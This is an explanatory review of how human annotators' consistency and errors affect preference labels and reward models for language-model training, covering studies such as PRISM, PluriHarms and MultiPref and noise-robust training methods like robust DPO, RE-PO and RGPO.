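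The analysis covers people who completed at least 100 tasks, which took five hours or more. A majority vote of other workers decided whether a description or an answer was correct. Checkers were counted as accurate when they agreed with the majority.

| Task | Workers | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy at the end | Average change per worker, up or down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describing images | 657 | 97.9% | 96.6% | 3.3 points |
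| Writing questions and answers | 128 | 88.4% | 87.5% | 3.1 points |
| Checking | 177 | 88.1% | 89.0% | 3.1 points |

Neither fatigue nor practice had much effect on accuracy. With practice, checkers went from 4.5 seconds per item to 3.4. The writers became a little more repetitive, and about 7% of those describing images relied on stock phrases that would fit almost any picture. Those phrases were true, so the shortcut didn't show up in the accuracy figures.

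Annotators' early accuracy predicted their later accuracy well. Hata and colleagues studied question writers who had completed at least 200 tasks and used their accuracy on the first five to predict their accuracy on the last tenth of their tasks. The average error was 3.4 points, compared with 6.9 for predicting that everyone would be average. Five tasks contained about 70 questions and answers, so chance alone would produce an error of about three points even if nobody's accuracy changed. A formula that used the first 200 tasks and allowed for a short learning period at the start reduced the error to 1.4 points.

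A developer shouldn't expect preference labels to give results this quickly. If annotators match an expert on about 75% of pairs, an estimate of one annotator's agreement rate from 70 checked labels has a standard error of five percentage points. That is as large as the spread between annotators assumed in earlier examples, so a trial of this length would identify the very weak annotators but rank the rest poorly.

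The study also covers only people who chose to stay, so someone who got bored and left after 50 tasks isn't in the table. Those who stayed could take a break whenever they liked. Hata and colleagues cite US Air Force research in which airmen's mental performance kept declining during long compulsory shifts. A full-time annotator with a daily quota may resemble the airmen more than a Mechanical Turk worker does.

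### Leaving instead of improving

The same researchers ran an experiment to find out whether workers were consistent out of habit or did just enough to get paid. They randomly assigned 1,134 people to a strict or a lenient standard. Each task contained 58 image descriptions to check, including three with known answers. The software rejected a task if the worker had made too many mistakes on their last 30 descriptions with known answers, unless they got all three right in the current task. The strict standard allowed one mistake in 30, and the lenient one allowed eight or nine. Half of the workers in each group could see their score and the standard.

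Accuracy averaged 93 to 94% under the lenient standard and 94 to 95% under the strict one, a difference that was not statistically significant. Workers under the lenient standard were this accurate even though they could have kept their pay with far less care. The strict standard did affect who stayed. Of the 267 people who faced it and could see their scores, 200 stopped working once their scores fell below it.

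For this task, then, a demanding standard screened out workers but did little to increase effort. The screening was crude, because a worker with 95.5% accuracy, which an earlier trial had found to be typical, has about a 39% chance of making more than one mistake in 30. The strict groups completed 16% fewer tasks than the lenient ones, with no clear gain in accuracy.

The experiment can't show that a record has no effect on effort, because a rejection cost workers money and lowered their approval rate in every group. It compared a larger risk of rejection with a smaller one. Accuracy was also high enough to leave little room for improvement, whereas preference labels leave more.

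### The same question two weeks later

An annotator's accuracy can stay the same while their answers change. If someone labels the same pairs each month and gets a random 75% right each time, they will repeat only about 62.5% of their labels from one month to the next.

*Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2023) measured this kind of self-consistency on four language tasks. Annotators judged whether a text was offensive, whether it was positive, negative or objective, whether one sentence followed from another, and whether a phrase referred to anything. The researchers recruited people on Prolific with approval rates of 100% and gave them the same 50 items from each task twice, two weeks apart. The 16 people who finished both rounds repeated 74.2% of their labels, with rates from 69.2% on the positive-or-negative task to 80.5% on the reference task. *Temporal and Second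 Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability* (Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran, 2023) had found almost the same rate, 74.5%, for hate speech labels.

The researchers had picked items on which earlier annotators disagreed, so people would probably be more consistent on an ordinary sample. But close calls are also common in preference data, and people with perfect approval rates evidently still changed their minds about them.

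Annotators agreed with their own earlier answers about 74% of the time, while different annotators gave the same label 66.7% of the time. Two people with identical tastes, each as changeable as these annotators, would also have agreed only about 74% of the time. So most of the disagreement in this group could have arisen even if everyone had the same taste.

It would also have been hard to find unusually consistent people. The least consistent annotator repeated 67.5% of their labels and the most consistent 81.5%. The standard deviation was 4.3 points, compared with the roughly three points that chance alone would produce with 200 items each. Consistency varied much more between items than between people. However, 14 of the 30 people who started the study didn't finish both rounds, and they may have been the least careful.

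The interval between labels also affects consistency. Abercrombie and colleagues cite a 2010 study in which annotators matching words in translated sentences became steadily less consistent as the gap grew from one week to two weeks to a month. A 2017 study of rating scales found a similar decline over gaps of a few minutes to a few days. A developer who repeats items within one session is therefore partly measuring how well annotators remember their earlier labels.

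Self-consistency can help distinguish annotators with different taste from careless ones. In principle it can also distinguish subjective items from ambiguous ones, on which people contradict themselves as well as one another. Abercrombie and colleagues tested this by asking two experts to classify items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. The experts' classifications didn't match the measured patterns, and they often disagreed with each other (kappa ranged from 0.02 to 0.47 depending on the task). The logic is sound, but it is hard to apply to a single item.

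Expertise doesn't guarantee consistency either. *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026) reports on an expert who divided three Sumerian myths into segments and gave each segment one of seven labels, such as "exchange" or "return". The expert did this three times, at intervals of five weeks to ten months. The segments began in much the same places each time, but the expert applied the labels inconsistently, with a kappa of only 0.17 to 0.29, despite having invented them.

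Three families of language models labelled the same myths with a kappa of 0.50 to 0.85. Their runs were close together in time, so the comparison isn't quite fair. Shvets suggests that suspiciously stable labels over time could be a sign that an annotator is using AI. A study of one person can't show that this test works, but the possibility is another reason not to reward self-consistency alone.

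### Similar questions, different scores

In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that many of the judgments used in RLHF don't reflect real preferences, because people answer questions they have no opinion on or form an opinion on the spot from whatever stands out. The researchers looked for signs of this in two public datasets, both of which use a scale of about 100 points. In PRISM, people talk to language models and score the replies. In PluriHarms, 100 people rate how harmful various prompts are.

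The researchers used software to find pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated, and called a pair inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points.

| Dataset | Similar pairs | Inconsistent pairs | Median annotator's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 683 | 19.9% | 56.4% |
| PluriHarms | 673 | 35.7% | 36.7% |

The last two columns can differ because the pooled rate counts every pair equally, while the median counts every annotator equally. Suppose one person rates 80 pairs and is inconsistent on 8 of them, and two others rate 10 pairs each and are inconsistent on 5 and 6. Together they are inconsistent on 19 of 100 pairs, so the pooled rate is 19%. Their individual rates are 10%, 50% and 60%, so the median is 50%. In PluriHarms, nearly everyone rated the same seven pairs, and the two figures are almost equal.

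Unequal workloads may not fully explain the difference between 19.9% and 56.4% in PRISM. In an appendix check at the same similarity threshold, 54.9% of 43,933 pairs were inconsistent, which is close to the median annotator's rate. The average gap between scores in PRISM, 23.7 points, is also hard to reconcile with the 19.9% figure. If only a fifth of pairs differed by 15 points or more, those pairs would have to differ by almost 60 points on average. The two figures therefore probably describe different sets of pairs, and 56.4% looks more representative.

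The PluriHarms figure, by contrast, includes some justified differences in scores. Only three of the seven prompt pairs made the same request in different words. In another pair, about school records, one prompt requested more personal details, and annotators rated it 23 points more harmful on average. On the three equivalent pairs, 16.7% of annotators' scores differed by more than 30 points, and another 12.5% differed by 16 to 30. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

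PRISM also contains exact repeats, in which the same person scored the same reply from the same model to the same prompt. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 of these whose scores differed by at least 15 points. They judged that 25 reflected no real opinion. One annotator scored a chatbot's polite reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another 14 seemed to reflect opinions formed on the spot, such as scores of 87 and 54 for a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. Four seemed to reflect confusion about the task, and one a real but unsettled view.

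Those categories are the researchers' interpretations, based partly on whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about that kind of content, so it isn't surprising that every greeting ended up in the "no real opinion" group. The scores came from whole conversations, and the same reply may suit one conversation better than another. A changed score also doesn't necessarily mean a changed preference label, since someone who scores more generously one day could still prefer the same answer. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that choosing between two concrete answers can be more direct than answering the survey questions that inspired their argument.

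### Does inconsistency change the result?

To see whether inconsistent annotators affect the final labels, the researchers grouped the PluriHarms prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy. They then calculated an inconsistency ratio for each annotator and theme:

$$\frac{\text{variance of the annotator's ratings within the theme}}{\text{average variance of random sets of that annotator's ratings}}$$

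A ratio near 1 means that the annotator's ratings vary as much within a theme as across unrelated prompts. The more consistent half of annotators rated prompts 13.19 points more harmful, on average, than the less consistent half. Removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by about 6.6 points, half of that gap, although the paper's abstract presents the full 13.19 points as the effect of filtering.

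According to Ghafouri and colleagues, removing highly inconsistent annotators also reverses the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Their more detailed account describes a simulation with five annotators per prompt. Compared with using everyone, 17 verdicts changed when the five came from the more consistent half, and 11 changed when they came from the less consistent half. The simulation did not test dropping half of the annotators at random, which would also change some close verdicts, so the results show that the choice of annotators matters but not how much of the change is due to consistency.

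The ratio is also flawed because it doesn't compare answers to the same question. Suppose five prompts on one theme range from mild to extreme. An annotator who rates all five at 90 gets a ratio of zero for that theme, while one who gives 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 gets a high ratio, despite paying closer attention to the differences. Uniformly high ratings would also raise an annotator's average harm rating, which could explain part of the 13-point gap even if neither group is more reliable.

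### Can screening replace a history?

Developers would have less need to track annotators over time if a questionnaire could identify inconsistent ones in advance. Ghafouri and colleagues tried to predict the inconsistency ratio from age, education, income, politics, religion, experience of online abuse and several psychological measures. They found no useful predictor in data from 97 PluriHarms annotators, and the results for PRISM were similar. Screening by personal traits therefore wouldn't work, at least for this measure.

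A work history could do somewhat better, but the lasting differences between annotators are small. In the researchers' statistical model, they account for about 11% of the unexplained variation in the ratio. Differences between themes account for about half, and the rest is specific to one person on one theme or is noise. On these figures, results from a single theme reveal little about an annotator. With 20 themes, about 86% of the variation between annotators' averages would reflect lasting differences.

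A short trial on the work itself already provides a small work history. Hata and colleagues could predict workers' later accuracy from a few tasks without knowing anything else about them.

### Inattention or no settled opinion

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that carelessness alone doesn't explain why annotators are inconsistent. They say inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks and answer consistently on clear-cut items, and that it depends on the wording and type of content. If inattention were the cause, clearer tasks and stricter filtering would solve most of the problem.

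This reply is convincing for the reworded prompts. Annotators' scores differed by more than 30 points in only 5% of cases when both prompts asked for public facts about executives at Goldman Sachs, but in 24% of cases for the reactor prompts. Someone clicking at random would have been about equally inconsistent on both. The reply is less convincing for the greeting that scored 10, 50 and 100, because a bored annotator dragging a slider would produce the same pattern as one with no opinion. Either way, the score contains little information about what the annotator values.

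The cause matters more when the developer decides what to do. A warning or a bonus might make a bored annotator take more care, but it won't help an annotator who has no opinion about a greeting. The developer would do better to remove such items or let annotators record a tie.

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5 to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items in between, until each person has 15 to 20 repeats. This would add roughly 5% to the cost. But with 20 repeats and a true consistency of 75%, the standard error is almost ten percentage points. Twenty repeats are enough to identify people who choose at random, but far too few to detect the small differences that Abercrombie and colleagues found between annotators with perfect approval rates.

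### Consistent, but about the wrong thing

An annotator can pass every repeat check while misreading the instructions. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one person may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third practical. Each could apply their own meaning for months without contradicting themselves. They would be reporting real preferences, though not necessarily about the quality the developer wanted to measure.

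A developer can't detect a consistent misreading of the criterion by giving the same person more repeated items. The developer has to compare how different groups respond to the same items, or interview annotators about how they understand the criterion. Gold questions help if they include cases where the likely misreadings lead to different choices, such as a warm but uninformative answer beside a blunt and useful one.

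Without feedback, experience doesn't correct an annotator's misunderstanding of a task. The workers in *A Glimpse Far into the Future* settled early on a way of doing the task and kept to it, and those who faced rejection tended to leave instead of changing their approach. Catching a misunderstanding in the first few tasks therefore leaves far fewer labels to redo than finding it after 5,000.

Experience can also make checks less informative. In the 2014 experiments on approval rates, experienced workers had probably learned to recognise common attention checks. Hata and colleagues wrote 11,290 different checks so that nobody could memorise them. A vendor that keeps its annotators for years needs a similarly large supply of gold questions. Otherwise, an annotator's good record will partly reflect how many of the questions they have seen before.

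### What a model learns from a small team

Another drawback of relying on the same few annotators is that a model may learn their habits along with the task. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) studied three datasets of language questions written by paid workers. They first gave the model a code identifying each question's writer. Then, for each of five small groups of writers per dataset, they kept the group's questions out of training and compared the model's accuracy on those questions with its accuracy on a random selection of the same size.

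| Dataset | Writers | Accuracy without the writer's code | Accuracy with it | Change on questions by unseen writers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 84 | 52.2% | 56.4% | −23 to −12 points |
| CommonsenseQA | 132 | 53.6% | 55.3% | −10 to +7 points |
| MNLI | 380 | 82.9% | 84.5% | −5 to +3 points |

Giving the model the writer's identity improved accuracy on all three datasets, though the gain on CommonsenseQA could be due to chance. The model did much worse on unseen writers in OpenBookQA, which had the fewest writers, one of whom had written 24% of its questions. To check whether the unseen writers had just asked harder questions, Geva and colleagues moved 10 to 30% of a prolific writer's questions into the training data. Accuracy on that person's other questions rose quickly, by 10 to 20 points in the two smaller datasets, so the model had mainly lacked exposure to the writer's style.

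Preference annotators usually choose between answers that a machine wrote, so their data contains fewer clues that a model could use to identify them. The findings apply more directly when annotators also write the prompts, as Anthropic's small group of regular workers did. A reward model could then learn to associate a style of question with a particular annotator's preferences.

To test whether reward models can predict the preferences of new annotators, Ouyang and colleagues divided InstructGPT's screened contractors into five groups, trained reward models on the preference labels from four, and tested them on the fifth. The reward models predicted the choices of contractors in the training groups 72.4% of the time, and those of contractors in the left-out group 69.6% of the time. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so the models' advantage over chance was about an eighth smaller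 for the left-out group.

That is a modest loss, but the new people weren't very different, since they had passed the same screening test and worked from the same instructions. The training groups also contained about 32 people, so the result provides little evidence about a reward model that depends on five. OpenAI's separate group of unscreened contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's about as often as the screened ones did. This is reassuring about the finished model, although a large improvement can be obvious even to people who would disagree on close calls.

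Ziegler and colleagues called it "perilous" to test a model only with the annotators who trained it, because the model can do well by exploiting quirks in how those people label. A developer who relies on such a test won't notice this. Geva and colleagues recommend using different people for the training and test data, which requires knowing who supplied each label.

A larger pool of annotators can also give worse results. *PrefMoE* (2026) reports an experiment on simulated control tasks that raised the number of annotators from 10 to 100 while keeping the number of preference pairs fixed. Standard methods did worse as the pool grew, because a single reward model had to fit increasingly contradictory judgments. A design that sends different kinds of preference to different specialised parts of the model performed about the same as the pool grew, but had almost no advantage over standard methods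 with ten annotators.

Nobody has shown that the same happens with language models, but it would help explain why developers like small teams. Ten people who judge alike give an ordinary reward model a clear pattern to learn, even if all ten misunderstood the instructions in the same way.

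## How annotator errors change a reward model

Random errors, such as one annotator's misclick, weaken the pattern that a reward model learns, but a developer can compensate by collecting more labels. A misunderstanding shared by a whole team changes which pattern the model learns.

### Random slips

Suppose careful annotators would prefer answer A with probability $p$, but with probability $e$ an annotator records the opposite of what they prefer. A label for A can come from someone who prefers A and records it correctly, or from someone who prefers B and slips. The share of labels for A is therefore

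$$(1-e)p + e(1-p) = e + (1-2e)p$$

If the error rate $e$ is 0.2, a 90% preference appears as 74% in the labels. In the Bradley–Terry formula, 90% corresponds to a score difference of about 2.2 and 74% to 1.05, so a reward model that fits the labels perfectly learns a gap less than half its true size. Errors shrink large gaps the most. A 60% preference appears as 56%, which reduces the score difference from 0.41 to 0.24. Even an answer that everyone prefers gets only 80% of the labels, which corresponds to a gap of 1.39.

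As long as $e$ is below 0.5, the better answer in each pair still gets more than half of the labels, but the Bradley–Terry formula no longer fits exactly. If A leads B by 2.2 and B leads C by 2.2, A should lead C by 4.4. Annotator errors change these gaps to 1.05, 1.05 and 1.34, and no set of scores can produce all three.

Slips also make each label less informative. The usual measure is Fisher information, which describes how precisely the labels can determine the score difference. When preferences are close to even, slips multiply the information in each label by $(1-2e)^2$. At $e = 0.2$ this is 0.36, so a developer needs about 2.8 times as many labels for the same precision as it would without slips. For a 90% preference, it needs about 5.9 times as many. The table uses the formula for near-even pairs.

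| Slip rate | Error-free labels that 100,000 labels are worth |
|---|---|
| 10% | 64,000 |
| 20% | 36,000 |
| 30% | 16,000 |
| 40% | 4,000 |
| 45% | 1,000 |
| 50% | 0 |

The same formula gives a rough estimate of how much more a developer could pay for better annotators. If all mistakes were random, it would be worth paying up to 44% more for a label from someone who is right 80% of the time than for one from someone who is right 75% of the time.

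It also suggests spreading labels across as many pairs as possible. If three annotators who are each right 80% of the time label the same pair, their majority choice is right 89.6% of the time and is worth 0.63 error-free labels. If they label three different pairs, their labels are worth 1.08 in total. Collecting several labels per pair, as Dawid–Skene requires, is therefore worthwhile only if the reliability estimates make up for this loss.

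### Errors with a pattern

More labels don't remove a shared bias. Suppose the shorter of two answers is better by 0.4 points, so 60% of careful annotators would choose it. If annotators give longer answers an undeserved bonus of 0.5 points, only 47.5% choose the shorter one. With 100 labels on pairs like this, the majority could easily go either way, but with 100,000 the reward model will almost certainly learn that the longer answer is better.

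In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) trained simulated figures to stand, walk and run. They asked 50 people to judge each pair of movements and used the majority choice as the label, which removed nearly all random slips. For comparison, they trained other figures on labels that software calculated from the simulator's scoring rule.

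After the first round of labels, when the movements were mostly random, the figures trained on human labels did better than those trained on calculated labels. After the last round they did worse. From then on, their average performance relative to training directly on the scoring rule was 61% for standing (against 96% with calculated labels), 80% for walking (against 91%) and 53% for running (against 60%). Metcalf and colleagues suggest that people struggled to guide the figures once the movements looked much like the target. Random slips can't explain much of this, because a majority vote of 50 cancels nearly all of them. People may also have had a different idea of the task, since the figure they taught to walk ended up running.

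A pool's error rate can also depend on the type of prompt. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) describes this as typical of preference data, with more disagreement on complex or ambiguous prompts. Suppose careful annotators would prefer the better answer 80% of the time on both coding and casual questions, but errors reverse 35% of the coding labels and 5% of the casual ones. The true score difference between the two answers is 1.39 for both types, but the labels imply 0.36 for coding and 1.21 for casual questions. A language model trained on these scores would gain over three times as much reward from improving its casual answers as from an equal improvement in its coding answers. A developer who knows only the pool's average error rate can't correct this.

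### Adding errors on purpose

Researchers can measure the effect of errors by adding them to a dataset and training on the result. Many of these experiments use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Cai and Li also used to train language models without a separate reward model. Each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ gets an implicit score,

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

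where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the language model in training gives this answer, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability before training, and $\beta$ is a constant that the developer chooses. If $\beta$ is 0.5 and training has made answer A four times as likely and answer B half as likely, A's score is 1.04 higher than B's. The Bradley–Terry formula turns this into a 74% chance that an annotator prefers A, and training reduces the same loss as for a reward model. Wrong labels should therefore affect both methods in similar ways.

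Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, treated a large reward model's scores as the truth and used them to label pairs of summaries and pairs of chatbot replies. They then introduced errors at rates from 5 to 50%. The errors were random in one version and more common on pairs with close scores in the other two. The researchers trained a small language model on these labels with DPO and counted how often its answers scored higher than those it gave before DPO.

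At the same error rate, all three kinds of error did similar harm. Below 30%, another 10 points of error reduced the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase reduced it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped when 45% of labels were wrong. This pattern may arise because a large dataset with 30% errors still contains plenty of information, while going from 40% to 50% removes all that is left (see the information table). Later papers sometimes cite only the 30-point drop, which applies to labels that are already close to random.

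Two papers from 2026 also found that training tolerates many random errors. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, replacing half of the training labels with random ones lowered a reward model's average accuracy on RewardBench, a common test, from 84.3% to 75.7%. With only random labels, accuracy was 53.2%, barely better than guessing. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, 33.6% of 300,000 simulated labels differed from their noiseless versions, and the scaling trend from the noiseless experiment still held, though slightly less cleanly. But those labels followed the Bradley–Terry formula, which already accounts for people sometimes choosing the lower-scoring answer, and slips add errors beyond those.

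Annotator errors can damage a reward model more than its accuracy suggests. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reversed up to half of the labels in Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless replies and trained two reward models, with 86 million and 2 billion parameters. Reversing 10% of the labels reduced accuracy by only 0.9 points. But the average score gap between preferred and rejected answers halved when about 16% of labels were wrong for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one. The slip formula predicts this pattern, since slips shrink the gap between two answers' scores before they change which answer scores higher.

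Labeling errors also made the smaller model rely more on answer length. The correlation between its scores and answer length rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of them reversed. Random errors can therefore give an existing bias more influence on the scores, even though they don't favor any kind of answer.

To see how this affects a finished system, Wu generated 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, used the reward models to pick the best ones, and scored those picks with a reward model trained on the original labels. When half of the training labels were wrong, the picks scored no better than random answers. The faulty reward model's own scores still rose as the number of answers to choose from grew, so a developer who watched only those scores would have thought the system was improving.

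Wu also found that reversing the labels on the closest 30% of pairs almost eliminated the score gaps, while reversing the clearest 30% left them largely intact. This is surprising, because a pair on which people are evenly split remains evenly split after a reversal. It also seems to conflict with the finding by Gao and colleagues that concentrating errors on close pairs made little difference. But Wu made the errors consistent by reversing every label in the chosen group, while in the other study even the closest pairs were mislabeled at most half the time. Until someone repeats the experiment, Wu's result is weak grounds for spending more on checking close pairs than clear ones.

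### A loss that allows for slips

If a developer knows how often annotators slip, training can correct for it. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, replace the ordinary loss with

$$\frac{(1-e)\,L_{\text{recorded}} - e\,L_{\text{reversed}}}{1-2e}$$

where $L_{\text{recorded}}$ is the usual loss for the label as the annotator gave it, and $L_{\text{reversed}}$ is the loss for the opposite label.

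When a model gives A a 73% chance of winning, the usual losses for labels favouring A and B are 0.31 and 1.31, as before. With $e$ at 0.2, the corrected losses are −0.02 and 1.65. If the annotator really prefers A, they record A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time, so the average corrected loss is 0.8 × (−0.02) + 0.2 × 1.65, or 0.31, the same as the usual loss for an error-free label. The correction works only on average, because each wrong label pushes the model in the wrong direction more strongly than it would under the usual loss.

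Chowdhury and colleagues proved that, to guarantee the same performance, their method needs roughly $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as many labels as ordinary DPO needs with clean data. At a slip rate of 20%, this is again about 2.8. The method needs more labels because its corrected loss removes the distortion from slips but can't recover the lost information.

In a test of the method, a model learned to write positive film reviews from 10,000 labels, 40% of them reversed at random. On a scale where 1 is fully positive, reviews from ordinary DPO averaged 0.88 and those from the robust version averaged 0.99, the same as with clean labels. With a separate reward model, the correction raised the average from 0.78 to 0.94.

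Real annotators seldom make errors at one known, uniform rate. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) reversed labels based on features of each pair, such as answer length. They also proposed a correction that uses such features to estimate an error rate for each pair. The table shows how often a one-billion-parameter model correctly ranked pairs in a test set without added errors.

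| Labels reversed | DPO | Robust DPO | Separate error rate for each pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.2% | 70.1% | 73.1% |
| 10% | 61.8% | 65.9% | 67.2% |
| 20% | 58.6% | 61.7% | 69.8% |
| 30% | 55.4% | 56.9% | 71.0% |
| 40% | 51.9% | 47.7% | 70.8% |

With 40% of labels wrong, robust DPO did worse than guessing. Estimating a separate error rate for each pair worked very well, but the test favoured this method because the added errors depended on a few features, including length, and the correction used length to find them. A distracted annotator's errors may not be related to anything in the text, though their other labels might reveal the problem.

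### A separate error rate for each annotator

If each label is recorded with an annotator ID, the developer can estimate an error rate for each annotator instead of each pair. *RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) does this while training the language model. It calculates the probability that each label is correct from the model's current predictions and the annotator's estimated reliability.

Suppose the reward model gives answer A a 73% chance of being preferred, but an annotator chooses B. If the annotator's estimated reliability is 0.9, the label has a 77% chance of being correct. If it is 0.6, the chance is only 36%, and training pushes the model more towards A than towards B. The annotator's reliability is then re-estimated as the average chance of being correct across all their labels. Annotators don't have to label the same pairs, because the model predicts a preference for every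 pair.

Labels may wrongly seem reliable because they match what the model already predicts. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that a badly misaligned starting model could give high confidence to wrong labels. In a test with two simulated annotators, one of whom became steadily less accurate, the estimates closely tracked each annotator's reliability.

They also trained on MultiPref, which gives each annotator a code. AlpacaEval 2, a test in which an AI judge compares a model's answers with those of a reference model, gave the following win rates after correction for length:

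| Training data | Starting model | DPO | With estimated reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, 227 annotators | Mistral 7B | 28.8% | 31.8% |
| MultiPref, 227 annotators | Llama 3 8B | 36.7% | 41.1% |
| UltraFeedback prompts, no annotator codes | Mistral 7B | 28.5% | 35.5% |
| UltraFeedback prompts, no annotator codes | Llama 3 8B | 40.8% | 44.1% |

In the last two rows, Cao and colleagues treated all the labels as coming from one annotator, and the method still helped about as much. Much of its benefit must therefore come from giving less weight to individual labels that are implausible under the model, which doesn't require annotator codes. They didn't run MultiPref with the codes removed, so the results don't show how much the codes added. Robust DPO, which assumes a single error rate, did no better than ordinary DPO on the UltraFeedback data, with win rates of 28.1% and 37.3%.

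*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) instead gives each comparison its own weight between 0 and 1, which works the same way as an annotator's reliability in Crowd-BT.

### Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed test of reliability estimates on preference data. Its method, Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO), uses past labels.

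It first applies the Dawid–Skene algorithm to annotators' judgments of which answer is more helpful. It then leaves out pairs whose most probable label is a tie, since DPO needs a preferred answer in each pair.

RGPO then weights the remaining pairs by how strongly reliable annotators agree. It ignores votes for a tie and adds up the reliability scores behind each answer. If a share $P$ of the total supports answer A, the agreement score and the weight on the pair's loss are

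$$s = 1 + P\log_2 P + (1-P)\log_2(1-P), \qquad w = \frac{\tanh(s/\lambda)+1}{2}$$

where $\lambda$ is a constant that controls how much agreement matters. Suppose two annotators with scores of 0.8 and 0.7 choose A, and one with a score of 0.5 chooses B. Then $P$ is 0.75, $s$ is 0.19 and, with $\lambda$ at its usual value of 1, the weight is 0.59. Three equally reliable annotators would have produced a weight of 0.54. An even split gives 0.50 and a unanimous vote 0.88, so the clearest pair counts less than twice as much as the most disputed one.

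Huang and colleagues tested RGPO on MultiPref, using DPO and two related methods, SimPO and IPO. For comparison, they also trained on labels that weighted all annotators equally. The table shows the win rates without and with RGPO. Arena-Hard is another test that uses an AI judge, and it has 500 difficult prompts.

| Starting model and method | AlpacaEval 2 | AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length | Arena-Hard |
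|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, DPO | 39.5% → 40.7% | 35.6% → 38.3% | 43.7% → 46.6% |
| Llama 3 8B, SimPO | 52.6% → 53.3% | 60.5% → 63.3% | 36.1% → 37.6% |
| Llama 3 8B, IPO | 43.1% → 43.8% | 42.0% → 42.9% | 51.9% → 53.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, DPO | 49.7% → 51.2% | 50.8% → 52.0% | 78.2% → 77.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, SimPO | 69.1% → 85.4% | 73.1% → 80.1% | 82.8% → 85.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, IPO | 57.9% → 59.1% | 54.6% → 55.8% | 81.3% → 80.9% |

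RGPO raised 16 of the 18 scores, mostly by one to three points, though SimPO with Qwen gained up to 16 points. All the training runs used the same random seed, so variation between runs could account for some of the smaller changes.

An ablation, which removes one part of a method at a time, shows which part helped. These results are for Llama with DPO:

| Version | AlpacaEval 2 | Corrected for length | Arena-Hard |
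|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 39.5% | 35.6% | 43.7% |
| Agreement weights without reliability estimates | 39.0% | 35.8% | 42.5% |
| Reliability-based labels without weights | 40.1% | 37.5% | 45.4% |
| Full RGPO | 40.7% | 38.3% | 46.6% |

Most of the benefit came from the new labels, and the weights did not help on their own. Other results also suggest the weights matter little. When Huang and colleagues used the agreement score itself as the weight, RGPO did no better on AlpacaEval 2 than ordinary DPO. The best length-corrected result, 39.1%, came with $\lambda = 3$, where a unanimous pair counts only 1.3 times as much as an evenly split one.

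### Better labels or fewer unclear pairs?

The new labels differ from the old ones partly because far more of them are ties. Equal weighting classed 12.3% of MultiPref pairs as ties, and RGPO classed 29.0%. RGPO therefore trained on 7,424 pairs instead of 9,177. Huang and colleagues present a 19% drop in time per training round as greater efficiency, but the number of pairs also fell by 19%.

Part of the gain may come from discarding unclear pairs, which doesn't require knowing who labelled them. Earlier evidence is mixed. Gao and colleagues found that removing close pairs helped when errors were concentrated on them, even though it discarded over half the data. Metcalf and colleagues found that training only on pairs with high agreement made no meaningful difference.

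Huang and colleagues tried to rule out this explanation by filtering the data by annotators' own confidence. This raised the Arena-Hard score from 43.7% to 45.2%, about half as much as RGPO did, and the length-corrected score from 35.6% to 36.1%. But the filter removed only 1,712 of 41,844 individual judgments, or 4%, while RGPO removed 19% of the training pairs. A fairer test would have dropped as many pairs as RGPO did, choosing those on which annotators were most evenly split.

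The reliability scores averaged 0.646 on MultiPref. Each score is the average of an annotator's accuracy on pairs where A is better, pairs where B is better, and ties, not the share of all labels the annotator got right. Someone who is right 95% of the time when there is a winner but never records a tie would score 0.63. Scores below 0.4 came mostly from annotators who had labelled very few pairs, so a developer who dismissed the people with the lowest scores would mainly dismiss newcomers.

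Huang and colleagues also tested RGPO on 11,824 pairs from HelpSteer2. The dataset doesn't identify its annotators, so they grouped judgments by their position in the data, treating everyone whose judgment came first as one annotator, everyone whose judgment came second as another, and so on. The six annotators they describe are these positions rather than individual people. The positions' estimated reliability ranged from 0.48 to 0.70, and Huang and colleagues take the variation as a sign that positions capture real differences in how people annotate. But if, for example, later positions were filled only when earlier annotators disagreed, the scores would reflect how hard the pairs were.

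RGPO helped about as much on HelpSteer2, without real annotator identities, as on MultiPref, with them. Excluding SimPO, which did unusually badly on HelpSteer2 before the correction, the average gain in length-corrected win rate was 1.5 points on each dataset. This makes it doubtful that knowing who gave each label caused the gain on MultiPref. Researchers could test this by shuffling MultiPref's annotator codes, leaving every vote in place, and rerunning RGPO. If the gain remained, linking each person's labels would have contributed little to it.

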